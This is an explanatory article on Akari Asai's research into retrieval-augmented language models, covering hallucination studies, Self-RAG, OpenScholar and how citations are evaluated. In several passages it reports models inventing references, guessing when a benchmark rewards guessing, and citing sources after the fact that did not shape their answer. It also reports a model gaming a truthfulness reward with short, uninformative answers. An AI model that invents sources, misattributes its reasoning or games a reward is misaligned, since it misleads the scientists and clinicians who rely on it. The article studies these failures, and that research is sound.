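# Akari Asai's public case for retrieval-augmented language models: hallucination, verifiable citations and openness

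## Who Akari Asai is and what the talks argue

Akari Asai is a computer scientist who works on language models (LMs), the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These models learn to predict text by training on large amounts of it, and they use those predictions to write. In talks, lectures and interviews, Asai argues that making the models larger will not by itself eliminate hallucination, which is output that states something false or unsupported as fact. Asai proposes models that search a collection of text when asked a question, write their answers from what they find, and cite the passages so that readers can check them. Asai also wants these models to be open, with weights, code and data that anyone can download and inspect.

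Asai earned an undergraduate degree at the University of Tokyo and in 2019 started a doctorate at the University of Washington, advised by Hannaneh Hajishirzi. During the doctorate, Asai was also a visiting researcher at Meta. The thesis, *Beyond Scaling* (2025), won a dissertation award from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. Asai then spent a year at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory in Seattle. In July 2025 Asai announced a professorship at Carnegie Mellon University starting in fall 2026, and is now an assistant professor there, according to *Three SCS Faculty Members Named 2026 AI2050 Early Career Fellows* (Kohlhaas, 2026), a university notice of October 14. The fellowship, from Schmidt Sciences, will fund research on AI agents that use scientific literature, data and tools, interact with laboratory environments, and evaluate scientific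 claims against evidence.

### How a retrieval-augmented model answers a question

In a guest lecture at Carnegie Mellon in fall 2025, Asai (2025) explained the idea with the question "Who is Akari Asai?" On the slide, a language model without retrieval answers that Asai is a Japanese voice actress.

The error occurs because a plain model has only its parametric knowledge, meaning whatever training has left in its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. It cannot look up a page about Asai. It generates one likely word after another, and for a person who seldom appears in the training text, those words may well describe someone else. The reply is as fluent as a correct one, and nothing in it warns the reader.

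A retrieval-augmented LM adds a datastore and a retriever to the language model. The datastore is a collection of text, which might be Wikipedia or several million scientific papers, cut into short passages. The retriever picks passages relevant to a question. Typically it converts the question and every passage into lists of numbers, with similar numbers for texts on similar subjects, and returns the few passages closest to the question. The language model, often called the generator, then uses the question and these passages to write an answer. For the question on the slide, a retriever might find a university web page and supply a sentence like the one in the slides: Asai is a PhD student at the University of Washington.

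By the day of the lecture that sentence was out of date, since Asai had left for Ai2 in July. Replacing the old page in the datastore corrects the answer at once, whereas a plain model needs more training. In *Frontiers of Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, a 2024 research statement, Asai reports that updating the datastore cut errors on time-sensitive questions, such as those about politics, by 40%. But the answer is still wrong if the page is wrong. The retriever may also return a passage about the wrong person, and the generator may misuse a good one. Asai acknowledges in the same statement that models often fail to filter out irrelevant text and that they write things their sources do not support.

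### Who deserves the credit

Patrick Lewis and colleagues at Facebook's AI laboratory and two universities introduced this technique in 2020 and named it retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Asai did not invent it, although people sometimes give her more credit than this history supports.

The most generous version is in MIT Technology Review's *Akari Asai* (2024), a profile for its young innovators' award in Japan, which credits Asai with a 2023 paper that was "the first in the world" to show that RAG curbs hallucination. It was not the first, because Kurt Shuster and colleagues, also at Facebook, had published *Retrieval Augmentation Reduces Hallucination in Conversation* in 2021. The 2023 paper added a test of 14,000 questions that measured where retrieval helps most, according to how well known the subject of the question is.

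Asai was an early and prominent developer of retrieval-augmented language models who helped to spread the method but did not originate it. Asai's own claims about being first vary. On the home page Asai writes that the doctorate "pioneered Retrieval-Augmented LMs, a novel class of LLMs" (large language models), and in the abstract of *Beyond Scaling* that it "pioneered the field". The research statement uses both "pioneering" and the more careful "among the first". In 2024 Asai called the study of hallucination the first large-scale quantitative analysis of its kind; in Scallan (2026), *Interview with Akari Asai*, it was "one of the earliest". The more careful claims are accurate. Asai was publishing on retrieval before the name RAG existed, with a system that followed links between Wikipedia articles to answer questions that no single article could answer alone. Asai also led a tutorial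 on retrieval-based language models at the 2023 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the first on the topic there. Lewis later co-authored a 2023 paper about retrievers with Asai.

### From "trustworthy" to "in the wild"

In *Press & Talks*, Asai lists more than thirty outside talks between June 2020 and February 2026, and their titles show how the argument developed. In 2021 and 2022 Asai was speaking about question answering across languages, or how a person could ask a question in one language and get an answer from text in another. None of the early talks were about hallucination. In a profile from those years, the Allen School's *Lost in translation no more*, Asai describes the long-term goal as "giving everyone equal access to information". So Asai first worked on retrieval to help people reach information, and only later to reduce hallucination.

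That second use appears in March 2023, four months after the release of ChatGPT, in the title "Adaptive and trustworthy NLP with Retrieval" (NLP is natural language processing, the field as a whole). The word "trustworthy" is new, but by the summer the titles use "reliable" instead, and "LMs" (language models) instead of "NLP".

In 2024 the title became "Reliable, Adaptable, and Attributable Language Models with Retrieval", after a few months with "Adaptive" in place of "Adaptable". "Attributable" adds a property that readers can check themselves by following a citation to see whether the source supports the claim, whereas they have to take a model's reliability on faith or on somebody's test scores. "Adaptable" covers the stale web page in the earlier example and, more generally, the ability to swap in a new datastore without retraining the model.

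Asai and six co-authors used the same title for a position paper that year, arguing for a research program. They gave three reasons why retrieval-augmented LMs were not yet widely used despite these advantages. Outside knowledge-heavy tasks such as question answering, the models made poor use of helpful text. The retriever and the language model interacted too little. And the field lacked the infrastructure to run such systems at scale. To address these problems in turn, they proposed reconsidering what datastores contain and how retrievers search them, building systems in which the retriever and language model work more closely together, and investing in efficient training and inference (running a trained model).

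For most of the first half of 2025, Asai's talks were titled "Beyond Scaling: Frontiers of Retrieval-Augmented Language Models". The title set the argument against the view that larger models would eventually solve these problems, which Asai told Scallan was "the prevailing belief in the community" when the doctorate began. The earlier complaint about adoption was gone, and the 2025 abstract calls retrieval-augmented LMs "one of the most impactful and widely adopted forms" of a broader class of system. Asai had spent the previous year persuading people to use retrieval at all, and from then on tried to persuade them to build models around it.

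In February 2026 Asai gave "Deep Research in the Wild" at Microsoft Research, the University of Pennsylvania and Oracle. The list of talks gives only the title, but Asai's slide deck on the same subject, *Deep Research Agents*, indicates how the argument had changed since 2025. A deep research agent runs many searches by itself and writes a long report with citations. Asai sorts questions for such a system by how hard they are to answer and to check. One search is enough to find that the world's largest ice sheet is in Antarctica. A riddle about an obscure fictional character may take dozens of searches, but the answer (Plastic Man) is easy to verify once found. A request for the state of the art in immunotherapy for cervical cancer has no answer key. A good reply needs credible, current sources and a citation for each claim, and, unlike in the first two cases, training a model to write it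 and judging the result are both unsolved problems. The title no longer mentions scaling, which Asai argued against in 2025, and the difficulty now lies in the kind of question that a physician or a scientist would ask.

### The job talk and Augmented LMs

"Beyond Scaling" was also Asai's job talk, the lecture a professorship candidate gives to a department. The abstract in the University of Chicago's *Beyond Scaling* (2025), for a talk on March 6, matches the one in Harvard SEAS's *Beyond Scaling* word for word. This abstract is the most compact statement of the whole case, and the 2024 research statement follows the same three steps in more detail.

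Asai first argues that retrieval is necessary because language models hallucinate and their knowledge goes out of date. The research statement adds that retrieval can reduce the computation needed for training. With a datastore of 1.4 trillion tokens (word fragments), a retrieval-augmented model performed about as well on several tasks as much larger models without retrieval. It took less computation to train, and building the datastore added a modest amount.

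The middle of the talk is about how to build these systems well. Asai argues that combining an off-the-shelf retriever with an off-the-shelf model is not good enough, because the model was never trained to use the retrieved passages. Self-RAG, Asai's best-known method, trains the model to decide when to search and to criticize its own output. TART is a retriever that accepts an instruction along with the query, because the same query can call for different documents depending on who asks. The instruction might be to find famous papers on the topic, a Python implementation, or industry applications in the news.

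Asai then turns to applications, mainly OpenScholar, a system that answers scientists' questions from the research literature and had more than 30,000 users by early 2025. The research statement also includes a second application, the older work on languages with little text online.

The conclusion extends beyond retrieval. Asai calls a model that works by itself "monolithic" and proposes replacing it with Augmented LMs, the abstract's term for language models designed, trained and deployed together with complementary modules. These modules could include a retriever, a tool that verifies claims or a specialized model for a field such as medicine. Asai emphasizes training, objecting in the interview with Scallan to treating retrieval as "an afterthought or a plug-in" and calling for models "natively trained" to use their components. The research statement lists what this would require, including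 training objectives that carry feedback from one component to another and hardware that relies less on graphics processors alone and more on memory and fast data transfer.

It is close to a matter of logic that a model's knowledge goes stale, since text from last year cannot contain this morning's news. A model of any size must therefore either look things up or keep training. Whether scaling can fix hallucination is an empirical question. A larger model might memorize more obscure facts or learn to admit that it does not know, but only tests can settle whether it does so well enough. Asai's claim in the research statement that scaling "alone" does not resolve these issues is modest and compatible with a good deal of scaling. The commercial deep research agents that Asai now names as competitors come from companies that build very large models and also have those models search, so they are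 evidence for augmentation but not against size.

### What kind of worry this is

Asai's abstracts, slides, research statement, thesis and interview are available in writing. Asai also lists four public recordings: the 2023 ACL tutorial, the June 2025 thesis defense, the Carnegie Mellon lecture and a November 2025 panel discussion. There is also an episode of the Delta Podcast. OpenPodme's *Ep. 55*, a directory page headed by a later episode, lists it as number 34, at 28 minutes, with no transcript. Asai's summary of the episode mentions a path into computer science, progress in augmented LMs and agents, and remaining challenges.

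In the abstracts, the research statement and the interview, the danger Asai describes is that an expert will rely on a wrong answer. Her recurring examples are scientific research, software development and medical diagnosis. MIT Technology Review quotes her aim as "an LLM that specialists can trust to automate critical tasks". This is a safety concern in the sense that an engineer would call an instrument unsafe if it gave false readings.

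In the research statement, Asai writes of uncertainty about language models' "potential for catastrophic failures" and about whether scaling can reduce the risk. This sentence opens a passage on factual errors, rare facts and the cost of training, which does not discuss AI escaping human control or helping someone build a weapon. Elsewhere, Asai promises to assess the risks of medical systems with clinicians, and tells Scallan that "understanding their risks" is among the remaining challenges of language models, without saying which risks.

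Asai takes no position in these texts on regulation or on catastrophic risk in the wider sense. That doesn't mean Asai is indifferent or skeptical, because job talks and research statements are meant to present a candidate's own research, and Scallan asked about Asai's dissertation and career. The texts also wouldn't include a view that Asai gave only aloud, on the podcast or in answer to a question after a lecture.

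## Hallucination: why Asai says larger models are not enough

Asai's case that scale needs retrieval beside it makes three claims about facts and draws a conclusion from them:

- Language models err most on long-tail facts, which concern little-known subjects and appear rarely in training text.
- A larger model recalls more about well-known subjects but hardly more about obscure ones.
- Retrieved text corrects many of the errors on obscure subjects.
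- A model that must be right about obscure subjects therefore needs retrieval, whatever its size.

The conclusion also depends on an unlisted assumption that no other remedy would work as well. A model might instead reason for longer before answering, or learn to say that it doesn't know.

### The PopQA study

All three claims come from *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022), the paper that MIT Technology Review singled out. Mallen, Asai and colleagues built its set of 14,000 questions, PopQA, by putting facts from Wikidata, a public database, into templates such as "Who was the director of" followed by a film. The questions cover sixteen relationships, including occupation, place of birth and author. For each question, the team recorded the monthly views of the subject's Wikipedia page as a rough measure of how much the web discusses that subject.

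They then tested ten models without any lookup, from one with 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers in its weights) up to GPT-3. The best version of GPT-3 got 35% right and the 20-billion-parameter GPT-Neo got 25%. Nearly all of the gain from size came from popular subjects. On the 4,000 least popular questions, GPT-Neo scored 15% with 6 billion parameters and 16% with 20 billion, and GPT-3 scored 19%. Some of those right answers were probably guesses, since a person's name often suggests their nationality. They concluded that larger models can reliably recall somewhat less popular facts, but that this improvement would not reach "far into the long tail for practical model scales".

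The team next tried four ways of helping the models. BM25, a search method that matches words, and Contriever, which compares texts by their numerical representations, each supplied one paragraph from Wikipedia. With GenRead, the model writes its own background paragraph instead of looking one up, then answers from it. The fourth method, Adaptive Retrieval, was the team's own. Contriever raised GPT-3's accuracy by 7 percentage points, and with its help a model of 2.7 billion parameters beat unaided GPT-3 on the least popular questions.

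The 7-point gain is a net figure. Contriever turned a wrong answer from GPT-3 into a right one on 17% of all the questions, but turned a right answer into a wrong one on 10%. The retrieved paragraph contained the answer in 88% of the cases where retrieval helped and only 14% of those where it did harm, so the model usually lost a correct answer because of a paragraph that didn't contain it. Another 49% of the questions came out wrong with or without retrieval. Retrieval thus corrected about a quarter of GPT-3's errors, and the retriever was the main obstacle to correcting more.

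Retrieval did harm mostly on questions about well-known subjects, which GPT-3 could answer without the retrieved paragraph. Adaptive Retrieval therefore searches only if the subject's page views fall below a threshold, which the team set separately for each type of relationship. Switching between Contriever and GenRead in this way raised GPT-3's accuracy to 46.5%, 5.3 points above the best method that treated all questions alike. Adaptive Retrieval works on PopQA because every question has a view count and a template. Ordinary questions have neither, and the method does not stop a bad retrieved paragraph from misleading the model.

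### How Self-RAG chooses a sentence

To deal with both problems, Asai, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Self-RAG*, trained the language model itself to decide when to search and to grade what it wrote. Along with its text, the model produces four kinds of label:

- whether to retrieve: yes, no, or continue with the evidence it already has;
- whether a retrieved passage is relevant to the question;
- whether the passage supports the sentence fully, partially or not at all;
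- how useful the answer is, from 1 to 5.

Paying people to label enough text would have cost too much, so the team had GPT-4 label between 4,000 and 20,000 examples of each kind. They trained a smaller model, the critic, to imitate those labels, and its labels matched GPT-4's more than 90% of the time on most kinds. The team then used the critic to add labels throughout 150,000 pairs of instructions and answers, with passages added wherever a search would help. They trained Llama 2, an open model from Meta, on the result by ordinary next-word prediction. The finished model produces the labels without the critic.

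It answers one sentence at a time. If the probability of "yes, retrieve" exceeds a threshold, the retriever fetches several passages and the model writes a candidate sentence from each. It ranks the candidates with this formula:

score = *p* + (1.0 × relevance) + (1.0 × support) + (0.5 × usefulness)

Here *p* is the probability that the model assigns to the sentence, given the question, the passage and the text so far. Each other term is the probability of the best label of its kind, divided by the total probability of all labels of that kind. Suppose the model gives "fully supported" a probability of 0.72, "partially supported" 0.06 and "no support" 0.02. The support term is then 0.72 divided by 0.80, or 0.90. The weights are the defaults, and a user can change them without retraining the model. The system carries the two best partial answers forward to the next sentence.

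Take the question from Asai's lecture, "Who is Akari Asai?" All the passages, sentences and numbers in this table are invented.

| Retrieved passage | Candidate sentence | *p* | Relevance | Support | Usefulness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University web page | Akari Asai is a computer scientist who works on language models. | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 2.45 |
| Conference program listing Asai as a speaker | Akari Asai is a computer scientist who lives in Seattle. | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 1.75 |
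| Article on an actress with the same surname | Akari Asai is a Japanese voice actress. | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 1.10 |

The model assigns the highest probability to the sentence about the voice actress, which would rank first on that basis alone, with a score of 0.80 against 0.65 and 0.60 for the others. Adding the relevance and support terms moves it to last place. But the same model writes and grades the sentence, so a confident grading mistake can lead it to choose a false one. The paper acknowledges that Self-RAG can still produce statements that its citations do not fully support.

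Self-RAG's results were good for 2023 but are now dated. On 1,399 PopQA questions about subjects with fewer than 100 page views a month, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 scored 14.7% alone, 38.2% with ordinary retrieval and 54.9% when trained as Self-RAG. ChatGPT with retrieval scored 50.8%. Llama 2 reached 48.7% with retrieval after training on the same instructions and answers without labels or passages, so Self-RAG's own contribution was about 6 points. On TriviaQA, a set of general trivia questions, ChatGPT did best without retrieval (74.3%) and dropped to 65.7% with it, the same kind of harm that the PopQA study had found. Researchers still compare new methods with Self-RAG. *Bridging the Long-Tail Gap* (2026) does so using the original Llama 2 version.

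### The cost of storing a fact

Asai's argument that a datastore saves computation in training would hold even if a large enough model could memorize everything. Shao, He and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Retrieval-Based Language Models with a Trillion-Token Datastore*, which Asai co-authored, attributed that saving to how little computation it takes to index text for search. A small retriever, in this case with 177 million parameters, indexes the text in one pass. Training runs the text through a language model that may be many times larger, then adds a backward pass to adjust the weights.

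The datastore helped more on some tasks than on others. The full datastore of 1.4 trillion tokens raised the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 from 64.1% to 77.0% on TriviaQA, and less than a tenth of it was enough to beat the 13-billion-parameter version. On MMLU, a set of exam questions that call for more reasoning, the score rose only from 45.8% to 49.3%, and the smaller model did not overtake the larger one. Lookup also adds computation to each answer, because the system must run a search and the model must read the passages. Shao and colleagues left that added computation for later work. A busy service repeats it for every question, which may eventually cancel out the computation saved in training.

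### What larger models recall now

Newer evidence contradicts the claim that size hardly helps with obscure facts. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) tested models without lookup on 1,094 questions about long-tail facts, many with more than one verified answer. Within the Qwen3.5 family, going from 2 billion to 397 billion parameters cut the share of questions on which the model recalled no verified answer from 81% to 8.5%. However, even the largest model recalled all the verified answers only 32% of the time.

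*Predictable Confabulations* (2026), which measured how well models recall scholarly references, may explain the flat results of 2022. Recall follows an S-shaped curve that depends on model size and on how often a topic appears in the training text. Models fabricate at the bottom of the curve, then recall climbs steadily and levels off at the top. If PopQA's rarest questions lay at the bottom for the models of the time, a somewhat larger model would have gained almost nothing, while a much larger one would have begun to improve. Recall rises with the logarithm of size, so each further step requires multiplying the number of parameters. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites earlier work that found the same logarithmic pattern for rare facts.

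Language models still have the most trouble with obscure facts, though for a different reason than the PopQA study proposed. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) used 2,150 facts from Wikipedia to test whether a model that gets a fact wrong lacks the fact or fails to recall it. To see whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the article's text up to where the fact appears and had it supply the missing detail. To test recall, they asked about the fact in four ways, two of them in reverse (for example, "Which band first played at this club?" as well as "Where did this band first play?").

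GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, yet they failed to recall 26% to 34% when they answered immediately. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least-viewed fifth of pages and 99.5% from the most-viewed fifth, but it recalled only 63.3% of the stored facts from the obscure pages, compared with 84.6% from the popular ones. Reasoning before answering raised recall by 20 points for the obscure pages and 11 for the popular ones. The models still could not supply about 11% to 12% of all the facts.

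This result weakens the case for retrieval more than it strengthens the case for larger models. Looking a fact up would fix a failure of recall, but letting the model reason for longer often does too, and that requires no datastore. Calderon and colleagues point out that anything with a Wikipedia page is fairly prominent, which limits the result. Longer reasoning also can't produce a hospital's private records or a finding published after training ended.

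### Learning to decline

A model that cannot recall a fact can decline to answer instead of inventing one. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), by Jackson, Keating and colleagues at the AI testing firm Artificial Analysis, measures how often models decline. Its test asks difficult professional questions, does not let the model look anything up, and tells it to answer only if it is confident. The "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers as a share of all the questions the model did not get right, including those it declined or got partly right. For example, a model that answers 60% of the questions correctly and has a hallucination rate of 50% gives wrong answers to only 20% of the whole test.

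In late 2025, GPT-5 and Grok 4 had the highest accuracy, at 39%, and hallucination rates of 81% and 64%. In October and November 2026, Artificial Analysis found that leading models' hallucination rates ranged from 4% (Google's Gemini 4 Argon) to 59% (OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra). The rate can also change quickly. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that it fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy. All of these models answered from memory, so retrieval cannot explain the improvement.

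In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI blame much of the problem on how the field grades its models. One of their mathematical results partly supports Asai. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a model fresh from its first stage of training should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. But they argue that later training could teach the model to say "I don't know", and that standard tests discourage it. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for that answer, so a model scores better on average by guessing a birthday at random, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right.

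Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold in the instructions and set the penalty for errors to match. With a threshold of 90%, a correct answer earns 1 point, declining to answer earns 0 and an error loses 9. A model with 80% confidence should then decline, because answering would earn it an average of 0.8 − (0.2 × 9) = −1 point. Some graders have moved in this direction. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives accuracy on this test a weight of 10% in the firm's overall index, and a low hallucination rate a further 5%.

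Declining to answer avoids hallucination but makes a model less useful. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), GPT-5 Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined about half of the questions.

Asai's closest thing to a reply came a month after OpenAI's paper, in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025). *Train for Truth* cites the OpenAI paper to support the view that more pretraining will not cure hallucination, and its method too rewards a model for declining to answer. The method uses retrieval to check answers during training. After the model answers a prompt, a retriever finds web pages on the subject, and a second model compares them with the answer. The answer scores 0 if the second model finds any contradiction and 1 otherwise, so "I don't know" also scores 1. Because a model could get full marks by always declining, the training also penalizes it for drifting too far from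 its original behavior. When that penalty was too weak, the model learned to write short, uninformative answers.

With the right penalty, the share of PopQA questions that the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 got wrong fell from 71.2% to 26.8%, and the model declined to answer 55.2%. The share it got right fell from about 20% to 18%. When the researchers made it answer every question, its accuracy was almost the same as before training, so it had learned to make fewer false statements without learning more facts. Readers still need another source for the facts it doesn't know, which is the best remaining argument for retrieval when a question is asked.

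But a model that searches can still guess. Kalai and colleagues point out that when a search finds nothing conclusive, the usual grading still favors guessing over admitting uncertainty. In *Hallucination-Free?* (2025), Varun Magesh and colleagues tested commercial legal research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters that search real legal documents, and found hallucinations in 17% to 33% of the answers. In some cases, a tool found a real ruling but misstated what the court decided.

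## Attribution: citations that a reader can check

As the legal research tools show, a citation can point to a real source and still be wrong. Attribution, which means linking each claim in an answer to a source that a reader can check, therefore takes more than a list of real sources. There are four separate things to ask about a citation:

- Does the source exist?
- Is it relevant, or would an expert have cited something better?
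- Does it support the sentence that cites it?
- Did the model rely on it when writing that sentence?

Asai's main work on attribution is OpenScholar, the question-answering system for scientists. Its design almost rules out invented sources. The evidence that its sources support its sentences is weaker, and its evaluation did not test whether the system relied on the sources it cites.

### How OpenScholar writes an answer

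In a University of Washington press release, Asai said that the team first gave a model Google's search data. The model might "cite just one paper, or pull from a blog post randomly". The team then decided to build a datastore of scientific papers and to train a retriever and a language model for it, in keeping with the objection to "plug-in" retrieval that Asai made to Scallan. Asai, He and colleagues (2024), in *OpenScholar*, describe how the system works:

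1. The datastore holds 45 million open-access papers, which the team cut into 234 million passages of up to 250 words. The retriever fetches the 100 passages closest to the question. The system also searches Semantic Scholar, an index of scientific papers, and academic websites.
2. A second model, the reranker, reads the question together with each candidate passage and scores how relevant it is. The system keeps at most three passages from any paper, favors papers that others cite often, and typically passes the best ten to the language model.
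3. The language model writes a draft with numbered citations to those passages.
4. It then writes up to three comments on its own draft. One example is that the answer covers only one type of task and should add results from others. If something is missing, the model also writes a new query, and the retriever looks for more passages.
5. The model revises the draft, one comment at a time.
6. Finally, it looks for claims that need a source and lack one, and adds citations to passages that support them.

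Self-RAG graded its sentences with a fixed set of labels, whereas OpenScholar's comments can be about any problem. The team built two main versions. OpenScholar-8B uses a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters, which they trained on drafts, comments and revisions from this process. OpenScholar-GPT-4o uses OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o without further training.

### Invented sources

*Nature* published the final paper in February 2026. The paper's abstract, which Price (2026) reprints in *Journal Article*, contains the project's most quoted figure, that GPT-4o "hallucinates citations 78–90% of the time".

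In the 2024 preprint of *OpenScholar*, the team tested GPT-4o without search. They asked it to list the titles of the papers it cited, then checked whether those papers existed. In computer science, it listed an average of 5.7 titles per answer, of which 4.5 (79%) were invented. In biomedicine the share was 95%, which is above the range given in the abstract. OpenScholar invented none, but its citations are numbers that point to passages the retriever has already found. GPT-4o would be nearly as well protected against inventing papers if it were given those passages.

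The figure is good evidence for Asai's claim that models cannot be trusted to cite from memory, but it does not show that OpenScholar cites better than a chatbot with a search engine. Neither the university nor *Nature*, in its press release (Nature Asia, *Computer science*, 2026), mentioned that GPT-4o was working from memory.

Newer models invent fewer references. Asai tested GPT-5 for a *Nature* news article that Human Progress excerpts. Without internet access, GPT-5 got 39% of its citations wrong, about half as many as GPT-4o. *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* found that 7% of 2,736 references on orthopedic treatment were invented and only 49% were correct in every detail. Wrong database numbers were the most common error.

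The number of references requested also affects whether a tool invents any. In *Comparative evaluation of artificial intelligence–assisted literature search tools*, a study using cardiology questions, no tool invented a reference when asked for up to ten. When the researchers requested longer lists, ChatGPT-5 invented 17% of its references, all of them after the eleventh.

In a study of nearly 18,000 papers, the share with at least one possibly invented reference rose from 0.3% in 2024 to 2.6% in 2025, according to Briefly's *Hallucinated citations are polluting the scientific literature. What can be done?*, which summarizes a *Nature* feature on the study. Language models are a likely cause of the increase but not of every case. The librarian Aaron Tay traced one nonexistent work to papers dated 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT. In *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, Tay writes that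 Google Scholar creates records for works it has found only in other papers' reference lists, which can make an invented reference look real.

The preprint server arXiv now bans authors when there is "incontrovertible evidence" that they did not check what a language model wrote, and Tay gives invented references as one example. After the ban, a peer-reviewed venue must accept an author's work before arXiv will take it. Looking up each title would catch most invented references, but not a real paper cited for something it doesn't contain.

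### Whether a source supports the sentence

The team measured support with citation recall and citation precision. Among claims that need a source, recall is the share that are supported by their citations. Precision is the share of citations that support their claim and add something that the claim's other citations lack.

Suppose an answer makes five claims and has six citations. Two claims have one supporting source each, and a third needs two sources together. The other two citations do not support their claims. Three of the five claims have support, so recall is 60%. Four of the six citations provide that support, so precision is 67%. The team's main measure, citation F1, combines the two as 2 × (0.60 × 0.67) / (0.60 + 0.67), or about 63%. A reader has to verify claims elsewhere when recall is low, and ends up checking sources that don't help when precision is low.

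The abstract describes OpenScholar's citation accuracy as "on par with human experts". In the *OpenScholar* preprint, experts scored 44% on precision and 42% on recall, and OpenScholar-8B scored 43% on both. These scores are surprisingly low for experts, who had to copy out the paragraph supporting each citation. They are probably low because the test was strict. A small language model judged each sentence separately, and the team found that a citation in a neighboring sentence often supplied the missing support. The scores are therefore useful for comparing systems, but they do not measure how many of OpenScholar's claims a careful reader would find supported.

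OpenScholar-8B's citation accuracy depends most on choosing the right passages. Its citation F1 on computer science questions was 47.9. Removing the reranker, which chooses the passages, cut this to 28.2, while removing the final citation check cut it to 44.0. Removing self-feedback raised it slightly, to 50.2, although GPT-4o benefited from the feedback.

A cited paper can support a claim and still be a poor choice of source. The experts who reviewed the answers complained that some of the cited papers were outdated or less relevant than better-known work. This may be partly because the tests used an earlier datastore that stopped at January 2023. OpenScholar also leaves out papers that it has no license to use, so it can miss the most important paper on a subject if that paper is behind a paywall.

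### ScholarQABench and newer competitors

The team also built ScholarQABench, a benchmark of 2,967 questions by experts in computer science, physics, neuroscience and biomedicine. Most of the questions have no reference answer, so for those the team could score only the citations. The abstract's claims that OpenScholar-8B beat GPT-4o by 6.1% in correctness, and a rival system called PaperQA2 by 5.5%, come from just 100 computer science questions. The differences are in percentage points:

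| System | Correctness | Citation F1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o from memory | 45.0 | 0.1 |
| PaperQA2 | 45.6 | 48.0 |
| OpenScholar-8B | 51.1 | 47.9 |
| GPT-4o with OpenScholar's datastore | 52.4 | 31.1 |
| OpenScholar-GPT-4o | 57.7 | 39.5 |

The "correctness" score is defined broadly. For each question, experts listed the points a good answer should include, and an OpenAI model graded the answers. Those points made up 60% of the score. The other 40% covered length, expertise, citations and quoted excerpts, which put GPT-4o at a disadvantage when it worked from memory. The team acknowledges that the lists also reward background material a question may not require, and that language models are good at supplying it.

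With the same datastore, GPT-4o scored slightly higher on correctness than OpenScholar-8B, so retrieval alone explains much of the improvement over plain GPT-4o. The rest of OpenScholar's design added another 5 points for GPT-4o and improved its citations. PaperQA2, also built on GPT-4o, cited as accurately as OpenScholar-8B, even though the team could give it only papers that were free to download.

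Stephen Turner, a data scientist at the University of Virginia, objects that these comparisons are out of date. In *OpenScholar Synthesizes Scientific Literature and Reduces Hallucitations*, Turner (2026) calls GPT-4o a "deprecated model that no one uses anymore" and notes that the paper did not test GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or current deep research tools.

When Asai tested GPT-5 with web access, it scored 55% for correctness on the computer science questions, according to the article that Human Progress excerpts. Human experts scored 54% and a version of OpenScholar 57%. OpenScholar's lead had therefore shrunk to 2 points, and Turner is right that readers can learn little about today's products from the published comparison. But GPT-5 reached that score by searching, as Asai recommends.

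### What the experts preferred

Sixteen scientists also compared the systems' answers to 108 questions with answers written by experts. They preferred OpenScholar-8B's answer 51% of the time, OpenScholar-GPT-4o's 70% and plain GPT-4o's 32%. The experts' answers won only 37% of the comparisons with OpenScholar-8B, and the remaining 12% were ties.

Length could account for some of this. Times Higher Education's *New chatbot ‘outperforms PhDs on literature reviews’* (2026) gives averages of 1,447 and 706 words for the AI answers and 424 for the human ones. It does not make clear which AI average belongs to which system, and it wrongly describes ScholarQABench as a second chatbot. In the preprint, OpenScholar-GPT-4o averaged 716 words, OpenScholar-8B 579 and the experts 290.

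To test whether length explained the scientists' preference, the team had GPT-4o shorten OpenScholar-GPT-4o's answers to 50 questions, to an average of 333 words. The scientists preferred the short version or called it a tie 75% of the time, compared with 77% for the full-length answers. Length was therefore not the main reason for that system's success. The team did not repeat the test with OpenScholar-8B, whose lead was smaller and could more easily have disappeared.

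The preferences are much weaker evidence about citations. In a sample of 59 explanations, 29% mentioned how much an answer covered and only 9% mentioned its citations. The scientists spent about five minutes on each comparison, and OpenScholar-8B's answers averaged 22 citations, far too many to check in that time. They also liked OpenScholar-GPT-4o best, although its citations were less accurate than OpenScholar-8B's. The team acknowledges that the scientists may have judged the quality of the writing more than its accuracy.

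The same problem arises when scientists use such a system in their own work. Min-Yen Kan, a computer scientist at the National University of Singapore, warned in *Science* that using these tools in place of primary sources "can be dangerous because there could be nuances that are lost". NUS Computing's *Open-source AI program can answer science questions better than humans* (2026) reports that Kan worries less about fast-moving fields such as AI than about psychiatry, where a mistake could harm patients. OpenScholar's own evaluation gave its top usefulness score only to answers that the scientist could "fully trust" without checking the details, which rewarded the habit that worries Kan.

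### Whether the model relied on the source

Ai2's *Now in Nature* (2026) calls OpenScholar a step toward research assistants that "show their work, not just sound convincing". A citation shows a model's work only if the model used the source. A model asked for the capital of Germany might recall "Berlin" from training, then find a retrieved passage that agrees and cite it. The citation would be correct, and it would look the same as one from a model that took the answer from the passage.

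Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call this post-rationalization. They define a citation as faithful only if the source both supports the statement and influenced the model to write it. They tested Command R+, a model Cohere trained to answer from retrieved text. After the model answered a question, they copied a short phrase from its answer into a different passage and asked again. The phrase added no evidence, so a model that cited passages for their content should have ignored it. When they put the phrase into a relevant passage that the model had not cited before, the model cited that passage 57% of the time, compared with 12% for a random passage.

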